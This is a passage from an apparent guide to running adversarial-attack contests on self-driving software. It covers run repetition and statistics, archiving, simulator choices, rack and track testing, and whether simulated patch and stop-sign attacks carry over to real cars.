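The table assumes that the runs are independent. If a simulation is fully deterministic, ten repeats give the same result and add no evidence that an attack works in general. For example, *SUV* (2026) reports six evaluations of a driving model on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes. All six used the same model and seed, and all scored 90.84. These repeats show that the calculation is repeatable, but the evidence about the model comes from the 12,146 different scenes. The scene scores had a standard deviation of 17.84, so if the scenes are independent,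 the average has a standard error of about 0.16.

To learn more from a deterministic simulator, the organiser has to change something that could vary in practice, such as the starting distance or the agent's random numbers. Bulat and colleagues did this in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator that reproduced every run exactly. They tested each gap between obstacles with five random samples of the robot's navigation program.

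The CARLA challenge used both kinds of repetition, running each agent five times on each of ten routes in each of two kinds of weather, for a total of 100 runs. The five repeats show how much the result varies under the same conditions, and the different routes and weather show how much it depends on those conditions. But 100 successes on ten routes don't guarantee a success rate of 96% on other roads.

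A simple formula helps to divide a limited number of runs. Suppose the average scores in different conditions have a standard deviation of *b*, and repeated runs in the same condition have one of *w*. With *k* independently chosen conditions and *r* runs in each, the overall average has a standard error of

√(*b*²/*k* + *w*²/(*kr*)).

If the standard deviation is 20 points between conditions (*b*) and 10 points between repeated runs of the same condition (*w*), then 100 runs split into five for each of 20 conditions give a standard error of 4.6 points. One run in each of 100 conditions gives 2.2 points. Spreading the runs over more conditions therefore gives a better estimate of how an attack works in general. Repeats are still necessary to measure *w*, and they are more useful if the contest only ranks entries on a fixed set of scenarios.

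Repeating runs takes time. In the CARLA study that used causal inference, one scenario took about 13 minutes on average, so 100 runs of that length would take almost 22 hours on one machine. An organiser can save time by running every entry a few times and adding runs only where the ranking is close.

### The same test for every entry

All entries and the clean runs should use the same scenarios and seeds. The traffic may still differ because other cars react to the target. That difference is part of the attack's effect, as long as the starting conditions were the same.

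A run's settings don't prove that the intended conditions occurred. Bulat and colleagues wanted to test cars turning left through gaps in oncoming traffic, but congestion lengthened some of the short gaps, so they measured the actual gaps. In the variant with the shortest gap, the oncoming cars hit each other before the tested car arrived, so the researchers excluded that variant. They also checked every parked object after placing it. Of 23 candidates for one experiment, seven passed all the checks outside the simulator but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started.

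Server load is another source of unfairness. Many teams submit shortly before the deadline, and if the server runs all their entries at once, their results may vary more between runs than those of earlier entries. A queue that runs one simulation at a time on each machine prevents this, though teams will have to wait longer. The organiser can also rerun all final entries after the deadline, in random order, and count only those results.

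When the organiser repeats a run after a software error, the server should log both attempts and the reason for the repeat, so that no team can choose the better of two valid results.

### Rerunning the contest years later

A contest can become impossible to repeat if its software or results disappear. LG's simulator LGSVL was used in earlier research on driving attacks, but LG appears to have stopped developing it in 2022. An old copy of a simulator may keep working for years, but not if it needs an online account or downloads its maps from a server that no longer exists.

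Moving to another simulator is rarely a simple solution. TransFuser++, for example, can't run in MetaDrive without major changes, because MetaDrive and CARLA represent sensor data differently. The results may also change. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that several studies have found inconsistent results when running the same test in different simulators. It describes a method of running tests in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. An organiser who has to replace a simulator could run old entries in both the old and new simulators for a while and publish the differences.

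CARLA is still available, but the competition built on it has been less stable. The CARLA team cancelled the 2025 challenge, citing unforeseen circumstances, and encouraged people to keep using the leaderboard on their own computers. More seriously, the leaderboard's old performance records have been lost, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its move to the competition platform EvalAI. Anyone who still has an old agent's code can measure its performance again, but can no longer check the result against the official one.

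Recent research gives a good idea of what to keep. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving agents in CARLA, provides its route files, seeds, software versions, sensor configuration and synchronous-mode settings. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests how well driving models follow instructions, also lists the model version, the controller, the private scoring program and the attempt that counted. For an attack contest, the organiser should archive:

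- the simulator itself, with its maps, vehicle models and textures, as well as the exact version numbers
- the container images, the model of the graphics card and the driver version
- the time step, the synchronous-mode settings and any delay added to commands
- the target's code, model weights, controller settings and rules
- all scenario and route files, including the hidden ones, and every seed
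- the entries exactly as the teams submitted them, with permission to publish them
- the scoring code and the rules that applied on the final day
- the logs of every run, including clean runs, crashes and repeats, with the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians
- the final results for each run, and videos of at least the leading entries

After the contest, the organiser should put copies of the files in at least two public archives that don't depend on the contest's website. If a licence forbids republishing a file, the organiser should record in the archives exactly where it came from.

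Outsiders also need to know how closely their results should match. If the winning patch caused a crash in nine out of ten runs, eight crashes in another ten don't contradict the original result, so the archive should give the number of successes as well as the verdict. The organiser should ask someone who didn't build the server to rerun the winning entry on a new machine, using only the archive. This should happen before the contest closes, because somebody will probably still have any file that is missing.

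## Realism and what it costs

A contest can be perfectly repeatable and still show little about real cars. Realism involves trade-offs, so the organiser should decide which kind of realism the contest needs.

### Four kinds of realism

Camera images are realistic if they look like a real street. Sensors and physics are realistic if they reproduce effects such as lens blur, tyre grip and delays. The driving software is realistic if it resembles what runs in real cars, and the attack is realistic if someone could carry it out on a real road.

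A contest can be strong on one of these and weak on another:

| | White truck task | CVPR 2026 challenge | WACV challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Game graphics | Real photographs | Artificial video based on real drives |
| Physics | The car brakes or crashes | None | The car's response is only a planned path |
| Driving software | A detector and a simple braking rule | Vision-language models from research | End-to-end models from research |
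| What an attacker would need | A truck and a large printed picture | Access to the images from all six cameras | A car to drive near the target |

The CVPR challenge had the most realistic images, but its attacker was the least plausible. The white truck task has simple graphics and an even simpler driver, yet its attack is the easiest to imagine on a motorway. Better graphics would do little to show whether a real car would brake for the truck. Adding a tracker, as the organisers planned for the stop-sign task, would probably help more and take much less work.

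### Four test settings

These are the main places to test an attack. The costs and numbers of entries are rough estimates.

| Setting | Cost of one run | Repeatability | Entries | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-engine simulator | Seconds to minutes on one computer | Good, with some variation | Hundreds | The attack changes how this software drives in a simulated scene |
| Neural rendering from recorded drives | Minutes on one or more powerful graphics cards | Potentially as good, but less tested | Dozens to hundreds | The attack works on realistic views of real streets |
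| Real vehicle facing a screen | Several minutes of car and staff time | Moderate, because the screen and room light can vary | Dozens | A real camera and the car's own software respond to the attack |
| Closed track | Perhaps 20 minutes, with a crew | Low, because the weather and the car's exact path vary | A handful | The attack works on one real car on that day |

A game-engine simulator draws streets that artists have modelled. Neural rendering instead reconstructs a street from camera images and can draw it from positions where no camera has been. The organiser gets realistic images without a team of artists, but needs suitable recordings of every location.

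A closed track is by far the most expensive setting. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on attacks against self-driving systems, cites a price of $250,000 for one test vehicle. If the car lasts for 1,000 runs, that is $250 per run before staff, track and repair costs. The survey rates simulation better on cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility, and real vehicles better only on fidelity.

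A moving car can also be tested without real hazards. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that runs on a self-driving car and inserts virtual road users into its camera images in real time. The car physically brakes or swerves in response. In an attack contest, the organiser could insert a virtual truck carrying a competitor's patch. The test would include real brakes and real streets, but not the effects of printing the patch or of sunlight falling on it. A car with lidar would also need matching false lidar data, because the truck would otherwise appear only in the camera images.

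### A car on a rack

The AutoDriving CTF organisers planned a cheaper way to involve a real car. Dark Tangent's 2021 post describes a vehicle on a rack in a laboratory, with a monitor in front of its windscreen camera. Competitors would change the virtual road on the monitor over the internet. For the road graffiti task, the car was to run OpenPilot, which can keep a car in its lane.

Because the car can't move, the organisers planned to intercept OpenPilot's steering commands and feed them into a motion model, a set of equations that calculates where the car would have gone. In a simple version, the path's curvature is

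*κ* = tan(*δ*) / *L*,

where *δ* is the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. If a car with axles 2.7 metres apart travels at 15 metres per second and turns its wheels half a degree to the left, it has moved 85 centimetres sideways after about a second and a half. That is enough to bring its side to the lane line in the earlier example.

The result depends heavily on whether the picture on the monitor changes with the car's calculated movement. Suppose the graffiti makes the lane appear 30 centimetres further left than it is. On a real road, the car would move 30 centimetres left, to the middle of the false lane, and then drive straight on, still within the real one. If the monitor plays a fixed video, the lane still appears 30 centimetres to the left however far the car has moved, so OpenPilot keeps steering left and the path calculated by the motion model leaves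 the road.

Dark Tangent mentions a "road video" but doesn't say whether it would change with the steering. To avoid false successes, the organiser has to redraw the scene from the calculated position at every step. Redrawing makes the test closed-loop but adds a delay between a steering command and the next picture, which the organiser should measure.

The plan included two ways of judging an attack. For open-source software such as OpenPilot, the organisers would use the system's logs. The logs can show the detected lane lines and steering commands at each moment, so a program can apply the same threshold to every entry. For a commercial car with closed software, they would have to rely on what appears on its dashboard.

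A dashboard is much weaker evidence. It may show that the car missed a sign, but not whether it would have stopped. Someone also has to read the display, and its design may change with a software update. The organiser could film every run and have two people judge the recordings without knowing which entry they are watching. A sensor on the steering wheel would help in lane-keeping tasks.

When the car is stationary, its wheel-speed sensors register no movement unless the rack turns the wheels, and its radar doesn't detect the vehicles shown on the monitor. Some driver-assistance systems may therefore not switch on. The organiser can feed false sensor readings to open-source software, but this is much harder with a commercial car.

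It is unclear whether the organisers ever carried out the plan. In 2021 every task ran in a simulator, partly because of the work needed to set up and judge the real-car tasks. The 2022 announcement from number6 repeated the plan, again with a car in a laboratory and remote players, but there seems to be no public account of the real-car tasks.

A later, undated DEF CON notice describes only simulated driving. The 2024 announcement doesn't mention attacks on a real car either, although it offers visitors a steering wheel to race the self-driving car in a game. The organisers may have found the rack too much work for a 24-hour contest. At five minutes per run, one car can complete 288 runs in that time. If 93 teams entered, each would get three runs, as long as nothing broke overnight and the organisers did almost no clean runs.

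### Do simulated attacks carry over?

A simulated attack can fail on a real car because the simulator drew the scene wrongly, a printer or screen altered the colours, or the real car drives differently. Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues tested some of these causes separately in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (2023).

They used a neural radiance field (NeRF), which stores a colour and a density for every point in a scene. To draw a pixel, the software follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving little weight to points hidden behind dense ones. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how to change an object's colours to push the car further off course. CARLA doesn't allow this calculation.

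The researchers first tried this with CARLA in the role of the real world. They built a NeRF of a junction from 1,800 CARLA images, then inserted two small cars and three fire hydrants. The attack looked for colours and positions of these objects that maximised

Σ *e*(*t*),

where *e*(*t*) is the car's distance from its intended path at time *t*. The sum covers a whole simulated drive, so the attack takes into account that an early error changes what the camera sees later. Finally, they put the altered objects into CARLA itself.

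They also attacked a small remote-controlled car that drove itself around a square indoor track. They built a NeRF of the room from 2,161 phone images and optimised a square texture at one corner of the track. They tested the texture both by using software to draw it into the car's camera images and by displaying it on a 27-inch monitor beside the track.

The table shows the total deviation from the intended path, averaged over five attacks. The units are the same within each row, but the CARLA figures cannot be compared with the model-car figures.

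| Test | No attack | Attack in the NeRF | Same attack in the test setting | Random textures in the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |
| Model car, texture drawn into its images | 48 | 157 | 248 | 46 |
| Model car, texture on a monitor | 48 | 157 | 76 | 47 |

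The attacks still worked in CARLA, but the deviation they added to the clean drive was only 28% to 45% as large as in the NeRF. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attribute the drop to visual flaws in the NeRF.

The attack on the model car was stronger than predicted when software drew the texture into the camera images. This shows that the attack could mislead a moving car, but the camera never had to photograph the texture. When a monitor displayed the texture instead, most of the effect disappeared. The car left the track only occasionally, and the results varied so much between the five attacks (standard deviation 48) that their average of 76 isn't clearly different from the 47 for random textures. The researchers suspect that the monitor altered the colours.

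When a car is tested on a rack, with its camera filming a monitor, the monitor is meant to make the test more realistic, but it can weaken an attack in ways that a printed sign might not. Before the contest, the organiser should show known colours on the monitor and compare them with the camera's recordings.

The study provides little evidence about road cars. The researchers trained the target network themselves and included images from the NeRF in its training data. For the CARLA target, they included these images so that the car wouldn't fail just because the NeRF looked slightly different. A contest organiser who attacks somebody else's software can't change its training data, so the target may make more mistakes in the NeRF even without an attack.

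*SoK*'s project page describes a comparison between drives in a full-size vehicle and a simulated drive. The researchers used ShapeShifter, a published method for making stop signs that an object detector misses. They drove the vehicle towards such a sign 20 times, starting from 300 feet (91 metres) away, and simulated the drive once on a similar road. They calculated the correlation between the detector's confidence in the real and simulated drives. *SoK* concludes that the results of representative attacks in an industry-grade simulator correlate highly with those in the physical world.

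However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that an attack will have the same result in the simulator and on the road. It shows that the detector's confidence rises and falls at the same points in both drives, but not that it is equally high. If confidence is always 0.2 higher in the simulator, the correlation is still 1. The simulated car may then stop at the sign while the real car drives past, because only the simulated detections exceed the threshold. Confidence may also rise in both drives because the sign looks larger as the car approaches. The organiser should therefore compare the detections themselves and repeat the comparison with an ordinary sign.

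Commercial cars are harder to study because manufacturers keep their software secret. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) examines sign attacks on these commercial systems. A manufacturer can also change the software at any time, which may be enough to defeat an attack. When Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues retrained their CARLA target on the attacks they had found, its deviation fell almost to the level of the clean drives.

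Physical attacks can work, as printed signs showed by misleading a small robot car in the CHAI experiments. But an organiser also needs to know whether a simulator's rankings hold on the road, so that the best of ten patches in simulation also tends to do well there. Testing this would require trying strong and weak patches on the same car, which neither the NeRF study nor the ShapeShifter comparison did for a set of competing entries.

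### Neural simulators

The AlpaSim challenge of 2026 uses neural rendering on a large scale, though it is a driving contest, not an attack contest. KE:SAI runs it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab at the University of Hong Kong, and describes it in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026).

The same organisers' earlier simulator, NAVSIM, was a compromise that needed less computation. It simulates the driving software's planned path for a few seconds without letting the software replan. A later version also renders images in advance for other positions, headings and speeds, and gives more weight to the situations the car is likely to reach. The first NAVSIM challenge, in 2024, attracted 143 teams.

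An attack contest could use this method for the road graffiti task. The organiser would render the road in advance from the centre of the lane and from various distances to the left and right, then paste each competitor's image into all the views. This would show whether the graffiti still works once the car starts to drift. The organiser would have to weight the views carefully, because an attacked car ends up in places that a normal car rarely reaches.

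KE:SAI also shows a problem with scoring a drive by its average distance from a recorded one. If the recorded car drove at 100 kilometres per hour, slowing to 70 in the same lane gives an average distance of 18.75 metres, while swerving 1.8 metres to the right and off the road gives only 0.90 metres. Competitors in an attack contest with this measure would score far better by slowing the car down than by steering it off the road.

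AlpaSim goes further than NAVSIM by running a full closed loop. The organisers have set aside thousands of private scenes in ten countries. Each entry must fit in 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second, so the contest also tests whether the software could run in a car.

This takes a lot of computing. If a test had 2,000 scenes of 20 seconds and the simulator ran in real time, one entry would take about 11 hours on one machine. One entry from each of 143 teams would take more than two months on that machine. KE:SAI and its partners pay for the official tests and limit every team to the same number of submissions. They also provide a smaller set of scenes for local testing. An attack contest could use far fewer scenes because it would compare attacks, not measure general driving ability.

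HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets, is also a platform for testing driving software. Such simulators partly ease the trade-off because they combine realistic images with a car that can react. Every entry can also be tested in the same scene. However, these simulators don't make the attacker more realistic, and better images don't improve the simulation of tyres or brakes.

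Reconstructions also add errors. A reconstruction is usually most accurate near the original camera's path, but a successful steering attack takes the car away from that path. The picture may become blurred or distorted just as the attack starts to work, and the distortion could then cause the crash. An inserted patch may also lack the shadows and reflections that a real one would have.

The organiser can check for some of these errors by comparing the target's output on the original and rendered images, as Challenger did for the artificial video behind the WACV task. But this works only along the recorded path, where original images exist. For other positions, the organiser can place the car off-centre without an attack and see whether it recovers. If it doesn't, the scene isn't suitable for a steering task.

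### MetAdv

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform that connects CARLA to physical vehicles. The platform is designed for attacks, although, like AlpaSim, it isn't a contest. It includes 23 methods for altering sensor data and 10 for camouflaging objects. A language model can also choose a nearby vehicle to threaten the target, and the software then adds more vehicles on risky paths.

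The platform supports three stages of testing. Software-in-the-loop tests run entirely in simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add physical equipment, such as a driving cockpit. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use a real vehicle. The listed vehicles are two small laboratory ones and five commercial ones, with models from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. Researchers can also record brain activity, eye movements and how often a human driver takes over.

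A contest could use the same interface to move an entry from simulation to a vehicle, which would save a lot of work. But the paper reports no attack results, so it provides no evidence that an attack made in CARLA also works on the vehicles.

The camouflage tests also combine two renderers. One draws the altered texture so that it can be optimised, while CARLA draws the background. If the two treat light differently, the camouflaged object may stand out for reasons unrelated to the attack. An organiser could test this by sending an ordinary texture through both renderers.

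Human measurements like Liu and colleagues' would be expensive to include in a contest, but they draw attention to the driver's response, which most attack contests ignore. Many commercial systems rely on the driver to intervene. If an attack makes the car brake gently for a false sign, an attentive driver may simply press the accelerator. A contest meant to assess such cars should at least report how much time the driver would have had to react.

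### Comparable results or convincing ones

Wong and colleagues argue for controlled tests in CARLA because results from a complete real system apply only to one car in one place, such as a university campus, and are very hard for other researchers to reproduce.

Their tests compared stopping and steering attacks across several agents, which would have been impossible in a demonstration with one expensive car. Such comparisons matter more than lifelike images for a contest that ranks dozens of entries.

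The argument for more realistic software is that an attack on a simple target may prove very little. Apollo and Autoware contain many of the parts a self-driving car needs, and either can run in a simulator or a real vehicle. If an adversarial patch gets past all of them, a carmaker has more reason to take it seriously. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such platforms can show a particular attack is practical.

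The *SoK* researchers developed the PASS platform to combine both advantages. One of them is Qi Alfred Chen, whose team won Baidu's 2020 contest. PASS provides a driving system with replaceable AI components, standard scenarios, scoring measures, and interfaces for adding attacks and defences. Most tests run in simulation. The researchers use real vehicles mainly to make the simulation more accurate, or for tests that are easy to set up safely.

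*SoK* gives three reasons for relying on simulation: attack results in the simulator resembled those in the physical world, simulators are improving, and a practical attack should work in a different environment anyway. The last reason is only partly convincing. An attack that works both in a simulator and on a road is probably robust, but one that fails in the simulator might still work on the road.

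In a demonstration, the researchers tested three published stop-sign attacks while varying the car's speed, the light and the weather. Two never made the car run the sign. The third, ShapeShifter, succeeded at 10 miles per hour but failed at 15 and above. The researchers couldn't reproduce one of the two failed attacks, so they imitated it by making the detector miss the sign at the published rates.

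These results support testing complete software, but they also reveal a problem for contests. If attacks from research papers almost always fail, most competitors will score zero and the organiser can't rank them. Attacks succeed more often against a simpler target, which makes the ranking more useful. An organiser who prefers the complex target can award partial points based on how late the car begins to brake.

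High-fidelity software also doesn't by itself make a result reproducible. *SoK* found that only 7 of 34 security conference papers on attacks against autonomous driving had published their code, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of sharing special hardware. The PASS team promised to make its platform fully open-source, but its project page offers the code only to selected groups. Outsiders can rerun a modest CARLA test more easily than a realistic test that depends on software they can't get.

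It seems best for a public contest to start with a simple, open target and add realism where it could change the result. After the contest, the organiser can test the winning attacks on Apollo or Autoware. Even if they all fail there, the contest's ranking of the entries is still fair.

### Many entries in simulation, a few on hardware

Although it was not an attack contest, the CAT Vehicle Challenge shows how to combine simulation with a real car. It ran in four phases from January to April 2017. *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* (2018) explains that teams had to write software that classified obstacles near the car's path. They worked with a simulator and data from the organisers' self-driving car, then submitted recordings of their simulations to qualify for the next phase.

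The finalists had two days to test their work on the real car. At the end, their software produced a file that the simulator could use to build a virtual copy of the surroundings. The car had also supplied data for the early rounds. An attack contest could likewise use data from a real car in its early rounds, then use the final to improve the simulator for the following year.

For the white truck, the organiser could test all entries in CARLA and choose five finalists. If a real run takes 20 minutes, two eight-hour days allow 48 runs. The organiser could use eight of these to test the clean truck and a blank patch, leaving eight for each finalist. Even if a patch succeeded in all eight runs, the lower bound for its true success rate would be only 63%, by the earlier calculation for repeated runs. With ten finalists, each would get four runs, too few for a reliable ranking.

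The main danger is that the simulation selects the wrong finalists. A patch may win because it exploits a peculiarity of CARLA's graphics, then have no effect once printed. The organiser can reduce this risk by testing the leading entries in a second simulator or with different lighting before choosing the finalists. The early rounds should apply the limits of the real test, including printable colours and a patch whose appearance changes with the lighting.

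It would also be worth testing a few mid-ranked entries on the car. If they do as well as the top five, the simulator is a poor guide to real performance. Testing only the top five couldn't show this, because they all scored highly in the simulator. Running four mid-ranked entries twice each would take less than three hours.

The organiser could add a stage between CARLA and the track, in which a monitor displays the patches to the camera of a car on a rack. This is much cheaper than a track test, and it shows whether a patch still works with a real camera and the car's own software. The monitor can weaken an attack, so the organiser shouldn't reject every patch that fails at this stage. Testing a printed copy in front of the same camera would show whether the monitor caused the failure.

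When a patch fails on the track, the organiser should save the camera images and run them through the target again to look for the cause without further driving. If the detector misses the truck in the images but the car stopped, some other part of the system prevented the crash. If the detector finds the truck, the printing, light or viewing angle may have weakened the patch.

Safety limits what the final can include. A foam truck allows a real collision at low speed, but testing a patch that steers the car into oncoming traffic requires an empty lane and someone ready to take control. The Lincoln that the PASS team uses has an emergency stop switch. If the target is a commercial car, the organiser should also agree with the manufacturer in advance on how to report a successful attack, because the public may be driving the same model.

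Finally, organizers must state in the rules whether the hardware result can change the winner. If it can, a team that led through weeks of simulation may lose because a passing cloud changed the lighting. A separate prize for the best attack on the real car avoids this. The simulated ranking remains a fair comparison of all entries, and the final shows which of the few attacks tested also worked outside the simulator.
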